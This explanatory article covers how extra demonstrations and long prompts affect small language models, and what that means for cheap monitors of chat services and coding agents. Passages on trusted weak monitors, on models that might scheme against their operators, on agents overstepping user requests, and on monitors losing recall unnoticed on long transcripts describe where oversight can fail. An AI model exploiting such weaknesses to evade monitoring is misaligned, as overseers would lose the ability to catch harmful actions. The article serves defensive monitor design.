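# When extra demonstrations make small language models worse, and what that means for cheap monitors

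## What is a cheap monitor, and what fills its context?

A monitor is a model that reads what another AI system receives, writes or does, and flags whatever looks harmful. Companies use monitors on chat services, to catch requests such as help with a cyberattack, and on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and browsing the web. A supervisor does the related job of grading another model's work or helping to train that model. Developers often use small language models for both jobs, which cost little to run and which some researchers consider easier to trust. Both jobs involve a lot of reading, and a small model that judges a single paragraph well may not judge the record of a day's work as well.

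"Small" has no fixed definition. Researchers who work with open models, which anyone can download, measure size by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and still consider a model with up to about 20 billion small. Commercial developers rarely publish parameter counts, so for their products we have to treat the cheapest tier of a model family as the small one.

### Tokens, context and demonstrations

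Language models take in text as tokens, units that average roughly three quarters of an English word. *Pricing*, the price list for Anthropic's Claude models, puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper at about 125,000. A model's context is everything it reads before it answers, including the instructions, any examples, and the text it has to judge. Its context window is the most text it can take in at once.

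Even cheap models now have very large context windows. OpenAI's documentation pages *GPT-5.6 Luna* and *GPT-6 Astra* both list a window of 1,050,000 tokens, although Luna is meant for cost-sensitive bulk work and Astra for the most demanding tasks. A cheap model can therefore accept a very long text, but the size of its window doesn't show how well it uses that text.

Part of the context may consist of demonstrations, which are worked examples that each pair an input with its answer. Someone running a video game forum who wants to catch posts about cheating could put a few old posts into the prompt, each followed by "violation" or "fine", and then add the new post without a label. The model tends to continue the pattern by labeling the new post. This is called in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the prompt alone. Its weights (also called parameters) don't change,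 so nothing it picked up carries over to the next prompt. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of demonstrations, and a many-shot prompt contains dozens to thousands.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled samples and is never given the written policy behind the labels. Gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, instead takes the policy as input each time it runs. An operator can change the rules by editing a text file, without retraining, but each new rule takes up room in the context. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

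### Why developers use small models

Checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double a service's bill, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper. In some of its launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of total compute to safety reasoning. A smaller checker is less expensive: *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter inputs to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to Sonnet's running cost. Both papers propose reducing the cost further with probes, which are tiny classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its text.

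Anthropic's current prices show how wide the gap between tiers has become. Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, costs $8 per million input tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5, which the company recommends for high-volume jobs such as classification, costs $0.10 per million for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 per million for longer ones. Suppose a monitor reads one agent transcript (the record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results) and gives a one-word verdict, so that the output costs next to nothing:

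| Length of prompt | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 tokens | $0.40 | $0.005 | 80 to 1 |
| 200,000 tokens | $1.60 | $0.10 | 16 to 1 |

At 100,000 transcripts a day, the shorter kind costs $40,000 with the large model and $500 with Haiku, and the longer kind costs $160,000 and $10,000. Haiku's price advantage falls from 80 times to 16 times because a prompt four times as long costs its customers twenty times as much. Cost alone therefore gives an operator a reason to keep a small monitor's prompts short. OpenAI has a similar gap, charging $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna, but it doubles both input prices for long prompts, so the ratio stays at 100 to 1.

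Speed matters too. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small classifier can run alongside the main model without delaying the first word of the reply. With agents, the wait can be harder to hide, because a monitor that must approve each command before it runs holds up the work whenever the monitor is slow.

Another reason to use a small model as a monitor is trust. If a powerful model might deliberately deceive its operators, a second powerful model monitoring it might do the same. Redwood Research's *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb…* argues that the easiest way to be sure an AI is not scheming is to note that it is too dumb to do so. A model counts as trusted if it is too weak to scheme or if its developers have tested it well enough. Some test results also favour small models. *Anthropic Offers Claude Haiku 4.5 a Smaller Faster and Cheaper AI Model*, from Enterprise AI World,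 recounts that Anthropic reported in October 2025 a lower overall rate of misaligned behaviour for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. But this was the developer's own automated test of one generation of models, and a model that behaves well may still be a poor judge of another model's behaviour. A model too limited to plan a deception may also be too limited to follow a long and complicated record, which is what the operator needs it to do.

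Small models don't necessarily judge short inputs poorly. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a moderation test in which a model had to apply several policies at once and got credit only if it applied all of them correctly. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 43.6%, and GPT-5 Thinking, a far more general model, scored 43.2%. The plain 20-billion-parameter model from which OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 32.1%, so training for the task added more than eleven points at the same size.

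Many operators combine the two tiers. OpenAI, for example, uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content related to areas such as biology and self-harm, and sends only that content to its slower reasoning model. At the Anthropic prices above, running Haiku on every 50,000-token transcript and passing 2% of them to Fable would cost $0.005 plus 2% of $0.40, or 1.3 cents per transcript. That is about a thirtieth of the price of using Fable for everything. But if the small model misses a harmful transcript, the large model never checks it.

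### Two ways the context grows

The operator's share of the prompt can grow as the operator adds rules for new kinds of harm and examples to try to settle borderline cases. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of third-party notes on OpenAI's model, recommends a policy of 400 to 600 tokens with four to six short labelled examples, but adds that the model still gives reasonable answers with policies of around 10,000 tokens. The shorter range is based on early testing, so it is a rule of thumb.

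One widely used monitor is the classifier in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. When Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* appeared, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the middle of the company's range. Its default prompt contained more than twenty rules on what to block, and users could add their own rules, exceptions and descriptions of what they trust. Adding context like this can improve a monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that after outside testers found weak spots, the company strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more facts about the environment it protects, and its miss rate on the testers' attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

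The monitor's context also grows with the text under review, which the operator has much less control over. Agents now work for hours without interruption. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents. Everything these agents do adds to the record that a person or a monitor has to check.

Anthropic's auto mode classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the output of its tools. When Anthropic added those parts, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Anthropic suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read, and that it leaves less room for the agent's account of events to influence the verdict. The comparison cannot separate these two explanations, because the added text changed both the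 transcript's length and its content. Any test that lengthens a prompt has this problem, since the added tokens always have some content.

Researchers have studied the two kinds of growth separately. Demonstration studies add solved examples and keep the item to be judged the same length. Monitor studies keep the instructions fixed and lengthen the item, usually with harmless material around a harmful passage. In both cases the part that matters becomes a smaller share of the context, so some of the damage could have a common cause. Other causes apply to only one kind of growth. A model may copy the answer in a demonstration, which can be wrong, or right but misleading for the case at hand. A long stretch of an agent's routine file edits has no answers to copy, but it can weaken a model's attention in ways that ten short examples do not. An operator can also delete half the examples without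 losing any of the item to be judged, whereas deleting half a transcript may remove the one command that mattered. A result about demonstrations is therefore a reason to test monitors on long transcripts, not a substitute for doing so.

### How to read a monitor's error rates

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and it depends on something outside the monitor, namely how common harm is in the first place. If a fraction *p* of all cases is harmful, and the monitor has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, then

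precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts and 1 in 1,000 is harmful, a recall of 90% means it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones. A false-positive rate of 2% means it also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 2,088 flags, or about 4%, are correct. Its reviewers would get more than twenty false alarms for every real case, despite error rates that look respectable, because harmless transcripts are so much more common.

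This is why developers care so much about performance at low false-positive rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible share of real traffic, so they compare classifiers at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and give the lower rates extra weight. The auto mode classifier, as Anthropic first described it, wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, a recall of 83%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 17% of its blocks would be right. The recall figure is rough because, with only 52 cases, one more or one fewer miss changes it by about two percentage points.

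The same arithmetic shows how easily a loss of recall can go unnoticed. Suppose that longer transcripts lower the first monitor's recall from 90% to 60%, while its false-positive rate stays at 2%. It now misses 40 harmful transcripts instead of 10, but the number of flags only falls from 2,088 to 2,058, which is hard to notice in the daily totals. If the false-positive rate had doubled instead, the flags would have risen to 4,086, and reviewers would have noticed the same day. To find out whether length hurts recall, operators have to run the monitor on known harmful transcripts at several lengths. They also have to look at both error rates together, because a longer context may make the monitor worse at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, or may only shift its threshold for flagging.

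### Two separate questions about size

Longer contexts could reduce models' performance without reducing it more for small models than for large ones. If every model loses ten points of recall on long transcripts, a small monitor still ends up worse than a large one, but only because it started out worse. Its operator would have no special reason to worry about transcript length.

Whether small models suffer more than large ones can also depend on how the loss is measured. If a small model's accuracy drops from 80% to 70% and a large model's drops from 95% to 85%, both lose ten points, but the small model makes one and a half times as many errors as before and the large one makes three times as many. A model that was close to guessing on short prompts can't get much worse on long ones, and its steady low accuracy is easy to mistake for robustness. The most informative comparisons use models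 of several sizes from one family, trained in much the same way, and test each on the same items at short and long prompt lengths.

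## Do extra demonstrations make small models worse?

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers mostly expected that adding demonstrations to a prompt would help a model, or at least not hurt it. The idea spread with OpenAI's GPT-3, which popularized few-shot prompting in 2020. Early context windows were too short to test it very far, so researchers concentrated on choosing better examples, as *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) recounts. After context windows grew, Agarwal and colleagues published *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), which *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) credits with pioneering the systematic study of prompts with hundreds of demonstrations. The added demonstrations improved performance substantially, although *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) notes that the returns diminished as the context grew.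 Bertsch and colleagues also found continuing gains, particularly on tasks with many possible answers.

Two years ago, the usual view was that extra demonstrations make small models worse. Since then, several groups have tested smaller models with a wider range of demonstration counts. In some of their results, performance rises and then falls as demonstrations are added, while in others it stays flat or keeps rising.

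### Studies in which accuracy peaks and then falls

Tang and colleagues call the effect over-prompting. They asked seven models to sort software requirements, which are sentences about what a program must do, into functional ones (such as features) and non-functional ones (such as speed or security). Four models were small: Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, Gemma-3-4B from Google, and Mistral-7B. The number before the "B" gives the parameters in billions. The others were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each prompt contained between 0 and 160 examples, and the main tests used the examples worded most like the sentence to be sorted.

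On the larger of two datasets, most of the models, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, were most accurate with roughly 5 to 20 examples and slowly got worse with more. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral-7B kept improving, and Llama-3.2-3B got worse from the start. On the other dataset, with more than 20 examples, Llama-3.2-3B either labelled every requirement functional or guessed.

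Size mattered more when the models had to choose among twelve categories. As examples were added, the scores of both Llama models and Gemma-3-4B fell steeply, the two GPT models hardly fell at all, and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples. Tang and colleagues suggest that 8 billion parameters may be a threshold for making good use of examples. Their own results fit this poorly, since Mistral-7B is below the threshold and held up, while Llama-3.1-8B is at the threshold and fell. Llama-3.1-8B did badly with 160 examples, but on the two-way task it matched DeepSeek-V3 with 10 to 20 well-chosen ones, reaching an F1 score of 0.95. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.)

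Hu and colleagues found a similar curve in mathematics. They gave four models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters a growing number of solved problems and repeated every test 20 times. Accuracy rose and then fell in all four. They also tested two long-context versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on up to 1,300 examples, and the accuracy of both dropped sharply beyond about 900. The 14B model's curve stayed above the 7B's throughout, which Hu and colleagues interpreted as greater robustness. But they plotted each model's accuracy relative to its own score without examples, so the higher curve means that the 14B model gained more from the examples, not necessarily that it lost less after the peak.

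The largest experiment is about translating code. Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025), in *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, collected 90,000 translations between six programming languages from three of Google's Gemini models, using 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 randomly chosen examples. Their main measure was the share of translations that compiled, meaning that the computer accepted them as valid programs:

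| Model | No examples | 25 examples | 625 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.8% | 61.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.4% | 61.8% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 55.1% | 55.9% | 54.8% |

A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, so the researchers also ran each one against a set of tests, and far fewer passed. Across all models and prompt sizes, 543 of 2,934 translations from Java to C#, two similar languages, were fully correct. This stricter score also peaked and then declined, as more programs crashed or gave wrong outputs.

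With 625 examples, all three models scored within three points of their scores with no examples. The extra examples cancelled most of the benefit of the first 25 and made each Gemini 2.0 Flash translation about 21 times as expensive. Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three, lost the least, but it had gained less than a point from the first 25 examples.

AdapShot tested open models with up to 1,024 examples. In its best-known result, Llama-3.1-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, fell modestly from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell further on QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. It scored 78% with 256 examples, 77% with 512 and 67% with 1,024.

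The rest of the paper's scores are much less uniform. Across the ten combinations of model and task in its main table, going from 256 to 512 examples raised the score in six and lowered it in four. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rose from 15% to 46% on one set of arithmetic word problems and fell from 48% to 23% on another set of maths questions. Swings this large probably don't reflect comprehension alone, because an answer had to match the reference exactly. Without examples, Qwen2.5-7B scored 20% on QNLI, where guessing would give about 50%, so it must often have answered in a form that the scoring program did not accept. Ou and colleagues also had a reason to stress how much the best number of examples varies, because AdapShot is a method for choosing that number separately for each question.

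Translation between human languages shows a milder version of the pattern. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) looked at languages with little training data and found that most of the benefit came within roughly the first 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations. Performance then levelled off or fell as the prompt approached the models' maximum length, and the size of the drop depended on the model and the kind of text in the examples.

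### Studies in which it mostly holds steady

The most careful recent test of small models found no general decline as demonstrations were added. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) gave five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters between 0 and 15 examples of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They drew ten different sets of examples so that no single set could decide the outcome. They also compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible labels instead of having it write an answer. This meant a model could not lose points for answering in the wrong form, so its score could fall only if it favoured the wrong label more often.

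Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B performed about the same regardless of the number of examples. Llama 3.1 8B was steady on two of the three datasets but got worse on QNLI as the examples increased. Llama 3.2 3B was erratic throughout, although it improved with more examples on a set of science questions. Across the fifteen combinations of model and dataset, eight had their best result with at least 8 examples and four with a single example. None did best with no examples.

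Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had the strangest curve. On the three-way dataset, its performance collapsed with up to five examples, and with just one it gave almost every item the same label. It recovered with more examples, and with 15 it matched Gemma 2 9B at an F1 of 0.81. If Dikaios and colleagues had stopped at five, they could reasonably have concluded that examples ruin this model. Because they tested no more than 15, they can't rule out a decline at 50 or 500.

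A study from July 2026 stops even earlier, at eight examples, but it includes cheap commercial models. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics:

| Model | 0 examples | 2 examples | 5 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
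| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

These are F1 scores. Both cheap commercial models held steady or improved, but with only 200 articles their gains are too small to distinguish from chance. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell sharply at eight examples. The 70B model, almost nine times as large, scored highest with no examples and stayed below that score whenever it was given any.

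The Llama rows should be read with some caution. Dwivedi and Soni attribute the 8B model's collapse to malformed answers, and they allowed each model only 20 tokens for its reply. The answer they print as typical of the 70B model is longer than that and names its topic at the very end, so the limit would have cut the topic off. They also used a fixed pool of examples and grouped them by topic. The table is decent evidence that cheap models can handle eight examples, but weaker evidence that examples damage a large model's judgement.

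In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, several small models improved steadily up to 32 examples and then levelled off without getting worse. When they had to choose among several categories, they were still improving at 128 examples.

### Does size explain the difference?

Most of these studies compare models that differ in much more than size. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of size, because it tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same questions. The questions used altered rules of arithmetic, so facts memorised in training were of little use. Under one rule, every sum comes out 5 too high, so 123 + 10 makes 138. The models saw solved examples and had to work out the rule themselves. The researchers repeated the test with five different sets of 405 questions.

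A model that ignores the examples and does ordinary arithmetic still gets about 20% right, because some questions have the same answer under both sets of rules. Scores near 20% therefore mean that a model has learned nothing:

| Qwen2.5 model | 0 examples | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples | Change from 64 to 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3.9% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 1.8% | −6.2 |
| 1.5B | 17.4% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.9% | −2.5 |
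| 3B | 19.0% | 29.4% | 31.7% | 31.0% | −0.7 |
| 7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% | +4.0 |
| 14B | 19.7% | 33.0% | 45.2% | 49.4% | +4.2 |
| 32B | 19.7% | 42.3% | 51.2% | 57.7% | +6.5 |
| 72B | 19.8% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% | +4.4 |

Size clearly affects how much these models gain from a long list of examples. Going from 64 to 512 examples lowered the scores of the two smallest models, left the 3B model's score flat, and raised the rest. But the 0.5B and 1.5B models never learned the rules, so their drop doesn't show that small models lost a skill. The 0.5B model followed the answer format so poorly that its scores partly reflect formatting errors. The 7B and 14B models are also small by the usual definition, and both did best with 512 examples.

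Newer small models did better still. GPT-5-nano, the cheapest member of OpenAI's GPT-5 family, rose from 19% with no examples to 62% with eight and 65% with 512, well above the 72B Qwen model. The full-size GPT-5 reached 88%. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these models benefit from reasoning at length before they answer, but they did not test this. Size still made a difference within the GPT-5 family. Going from 8 to 512 examples added 14 points for GPT-5 but only about 4 for GPT-5-nano, which had made most of its gain with the first eight.

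Stating the rule may be an alternative to adding more examples. In the same experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 71% when given the rule and no examples, but 47% when given 512 examples and no stated rule.

Hu and colleagues found a sharper contrast in board games. They had Qwen2.5 models of four sizes play against a fixed opponent, with or without records of up to three of the model's own earlier games in the prompt. With the records, the 1.5B model's win rate fell from 30% to 11% in checkers and from 45% to 20% in Stratego. The 7B model's results were mixed. The 14B and 32B models mostly improved, and the 32B model's win rate in Stratego rose from 60% to 80%.

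Each condition had only 20 matches, so one match changes the win rate by five points, but the pattern held across several games. A bigger problem is that the players did not all study the same examples. A weak player's earlier games contain weaker play, so the 1.5B model had worse examples as well as less ability to use them. We can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, tested how well 3, 6, 12 or 24 demonstrations could make up for a lack of instruction tuning. A GPT-4 model graded the answers from 1 to 5, and they compared each model's score with that of its instruction-tuned version. In English, Llama 3.1 8B trailed its tuned version by 0.76 points with 3 demonstrations and by 0.48 with 12, its best result. Llama 3.2 1B did best with 6, trailing by 1.34 points, but the gap grew to 1.63 with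 12 and 1.84 with 24. This fits the idea that smaller models reach their limit sooner. Yet the 1B model's safety rating rose from 3.51 to 4.26 as the demonstrations increased from 3 to 24. About a third of the demonstrations showed how to handle unsafe requests, and the model seems to have learned from these even as its ordinary answers got worse.

In some comparisons, the smaller model handled extra demonstrations better. Flash-Lite lost less than Gemini 2.0 Flash in the code study. In AdapShot's table, Llama-3.2-3B improved on all three of its tasks between 256 and 512 examples, while Qwen2.5-7B got worse on four of its seven. In the inference study, Llama 3.1 8B declined steadily on QNLI and the 3B model from the same family did not, although the 3B model was much less accurate overall.

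On this evidence, very small models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, often gain little from long lists of examples and sometimes do worse with them. Between 7 and 14 billion parameters, the outcome depends mostly on the model and the task. Parameter count doesn't reliably predict even ordinary benchmark scores. In the results that Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues compiled in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), Llama's 8B model beat its 3B model by only 0.2 points on an instruction-following test, and Qwen's 3B model beat Mistral's 7B.

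### What else could produce a decline

Some apparent declines happen because the prompt no longer fits in the context window. EuroLLM 1.7B, a multilingual European model that Ponce and Etchegoyhen also tested, did well with 6 and 12 demonstrations, but with 24 it collapsed on everything except safety. Ponce and Etchegoyhen think the likely cause is its 4,096-token context window. The older Llama 3 8B dropped sharply after 128 examples in the altered-arithmetic test, and its window could not hold more than 256 examples. A failure near the limit matters to anyone who uses that model, but it doesn't show how a model with a million-token window would behave.

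In two of the studies, the additional examples were probably also less relevant or of lower quality than the first ones. Tang and colleagues ranked their examples by similarity to the new sentence, so the hundredth resembled it less than the fifth. In Ponce and Etchegoyhen's test, the original three demonstrations came from earlier research on which ones work well, whereas GPT-4 wrote the additional ones. The code study's examples were chosen at random, which avoids this problem, but they may have been unhelpful from the start. The order of the examples also matters. Dwivedi and Soni cite earlier work in which rearranging the same examples changed accuracy by up to 30% in some models, more than most of the declines in this literature.

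Each added example also makes the prompt longer, and length alone may reduce accuracy. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), padding a prompt was enough to lower accuracy below what it was without demonstrations.

The effect of extra demonstrations also depends on the task. According to Ou and colleagues, Zou and colleagues (2025) distinguished tasks in which a model only needs to find a few similar examples from tasks in which it has to learn from all of them. Models coped with 64,000 tokens of examples on the first type, but some were already getting worse at 16,000 on the second. Finding a past case that resembles a new forum post is the first type of task, and inferring an unstated moderation policy from hundreds of past decisions is closer to the second.

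Missing results can also be misleading. Six of the ten combinations in AdapShot's table have no score at 1,024 examples because the computer ran out of memory. The missing scores are mostly for tasks with longer examples, which would be the hardest test of how well a model handles long prompts.

Finally, the studies tested old models. Dikaios and colleagues published in November 2026, but the five models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-5-nano is among the newest small models in any of these studies, and it showed no decline. None of the studies tested Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna, which an operator might choose for a monitor today.

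### How large is the usual decline?

Four of the studies, by O'Brien, Ou, Dwivedi and Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues, report enough scores for a rough count. Together they cover 21 combinations of small model and task, excluding Llama 3 8B, whose drop appears only in a chart. For each combination, we can compare the model's best score with its score at the largest number of examples it successfully processed.

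In nine of the 21, the model did best with the most examples, so there was no decline. In four the loss was about one point, and in five it was between 2 and 8 points. The other three fell by more than ten points: Qwen2.5-7B on two of AdapShot's tasks, and Llama 3.1 8B on the news articles. The median loss among the twelve that declined was about 4.5 points. Measuring from the best score somewhat overstates the loss, since the best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck.

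The seven larger models in the same tables did not clearly do better. Three of them, all in the altered-arithmetic test, did not decline. The other four lost 4 to 18 points.

A model can decline from its peak and still do better than it would with no examples. Only three of the 21 small-model results ended below the score with no examples, and none by much more than two points. But the no-example score is easy to beat, because several of these models struggled to answer in the required form until they had seen an example or two. The count also leaves out studies that published their results mainly as charts, including the one by Tang and colleagues, in which Llama-3.2-3B got steadily worse from the first few examples.

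## How does a longer prompt dilute what matters?

The demonstration studies show that accuracy drops with some long prompts, but they mostly don't show why. One possible cause is dilution. A language model spreads a fixed amount of attention over its context, so each added token can leave less for the tokens that matter.

### Attention as a fixed budget

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads work side by side, and each head lets a token draw information from the tokens before it. The head first computes a score for each of those tokens, which is higher the more relevant the token is to the current one. It then converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax, which raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total:

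weight of token *i* = *e*^(*s*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*s*₁) + … + *e*^(*s*ₙ)).

Finally, it adds up the information from all the tokens, each multiplied by its weight. The weights always sum to one, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it.

Suppose a transcript of *n* tokens contains a single token that matters, and its score exceeds all the others by *D*. Only differences between scores affect the weights, so we can set the other scores to 0 and the relevant one to *D*. Each of the other *n* − 1 tokens then adds *e*^0 = 1 to the total, and the weight on the relevant token is

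*e*^*D* / (*e*^*D* + *n* − 1).

If *D* is 6, the relevant token counts for as much as 403 ordinary ones. That is plenty in a short prompt and very little in a long one:

| Tokens in the prompt | Weight when *D* = 6 | *D* needed to keep the weight at 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.62 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 7.4 |
| 4,000 | 0.09 | 8.8 |
| 32,000 | 0.012 | 10.9 |

To hold the weight steady, *e*^*D* has to grow in proportion to *n* − 1. Going from 250 to 32,000 tokens therefore requires *D* to rise by ln(31,999/249), or about 4.9, and each further doubling requires another 0.7. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls this requirement steep, and a model can't keep meeting it as the prompt grows, because its scores have an upper limit. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, the weight on every token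 must eventually shrink towards zero as the input grows, though the input might have to be longer than any prompt in practical use before this happens.

The formula describes one head in one layer, but a real model has many heads and layers. One head may focus on the relevant token while others spread their attention, and later layers can use the output of earlier ones. A prompt also usually contains several relevant tokens. If 20 tokens out of 32,000 share the six-point advantage, their combined weight is 0.20, compared with 0.012 for a single token.

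The other tokens also vary in relevance. If the other 249 tokens in the 250-token prompt each score only one point below the relevant token, the relevant token's weight is 0.011, about the same as among 32,000 unrelated tokens. A short transcript full of nearly relevant text could therefore dilute a harmful command as much as a very long transcript of routine work.

### Dilution measured inside a small model

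Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* They trained BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, to read a collection of documents and a question and identify the document that answers it. Training used 256 documents at a time. They then tested the model on up to 10,000 documents, or roughly a million tokens, and measured how much of the output of one late attention layer came from the right document. For comparison, they trained a conventional search model from the same base model. It scores each document separately, so the documents don't compete for attention.

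| Documents | Right document's share of attention output | BlockSearch correct | Separate scoring correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The share of attention fell almost to nothing, but dilution can't explain the whole loss of accuracy. Separate scoring also dropped by 75 points, because a bigger collection contains more documents that look like the right one. Separate scoring and BlockSearch did equally well up to 1,000 documents. The difference was much clearer on another set of questions, HotpotQA, where separate scoring still got 79.5% right with 10,000 documents and BlockSearch got 0.5%.

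Gollapudi and colleagues then tested the explanation by multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, which roughly follows from the formula. BlockSearch's HotpotQA accuracy at 10,000 documents rose from 0.5% to 56.8%. On the first set of questions, it rose from 0.2% to about 17%, even though the right document still received only about 2% of the attention weight. A model can evidently answer correctly with very little weight on the right document, so a low weight doesn't prove that the model has missed something.

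*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) goes further and replaces softmax with a function that can give unpromising tokens a weight of exactly zero. The relevant tokens then keep their weight however long the text is. Only the model's developer can make either change, so these fixes aren't available to an operator who buys access to a finished model.

### Does length hurt when the content stays the same?

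To separate the effect of length from that of content, researchers have to lengthen a prompt without making the task harder. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* did this with good demonstrations, pairing 318 competition maths problems with paraphrased versions solved by the same method. When a model was given the solved paraphrase before the original problem, its accuracy was well above its level with no demonstration. The researchers then lengthened the prompt by either repeating that demonstration or adding solved problems on other subjects. Both kinds of padding helped at first, but as the prompt kept growing, both eventually pushed accuracy below the level with no demonstration.

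The repeated copies contained nothing false or irrelevant, so poor examples can't explain that decline. Dilution might, because each added copy shrinks the question's share of the prompt. Another test in the same study suggests that models can lose track of the question. Ministral 3 8B solved 87.5% of maths problems with no demonstrations, 68.5% with one long demonstration (a prompt of about 3,800 tokens) and 26.5% with three (about 11,100 tokens). In 64% of its responses to the longest prompt, it gave the answer to one of the demonstrations.

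Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts and the question. When the filler was essays, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and the question word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on these problems dropped by 24%. When the filler was blank space, its accuracy at adding up three numbers from a list still fell by 48%.

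In the most revealing version, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral 7B, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
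| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Masked tokens add nothing to the softmax total, so *n* in the formula doesn't grow and there is no dilution. But the distance between the facts and the question still grows. Du and colleagues link the loss in performance to training, which leaves models biased towards some positions in a text. If they are right, fixing dilution would not fully protect a monitor from long inputs.

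Better training might reduce the harm from longer prompts, because larger commercial models did much better than Llama and Mistral when the added text was blank space. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and at most about 3 on the other tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school maths and lost no more than 4 on the other tasks. However, these models differ from Llama and Mistral in much more than size, and 30,000 tokens is close to the limit of Mistral's context window.

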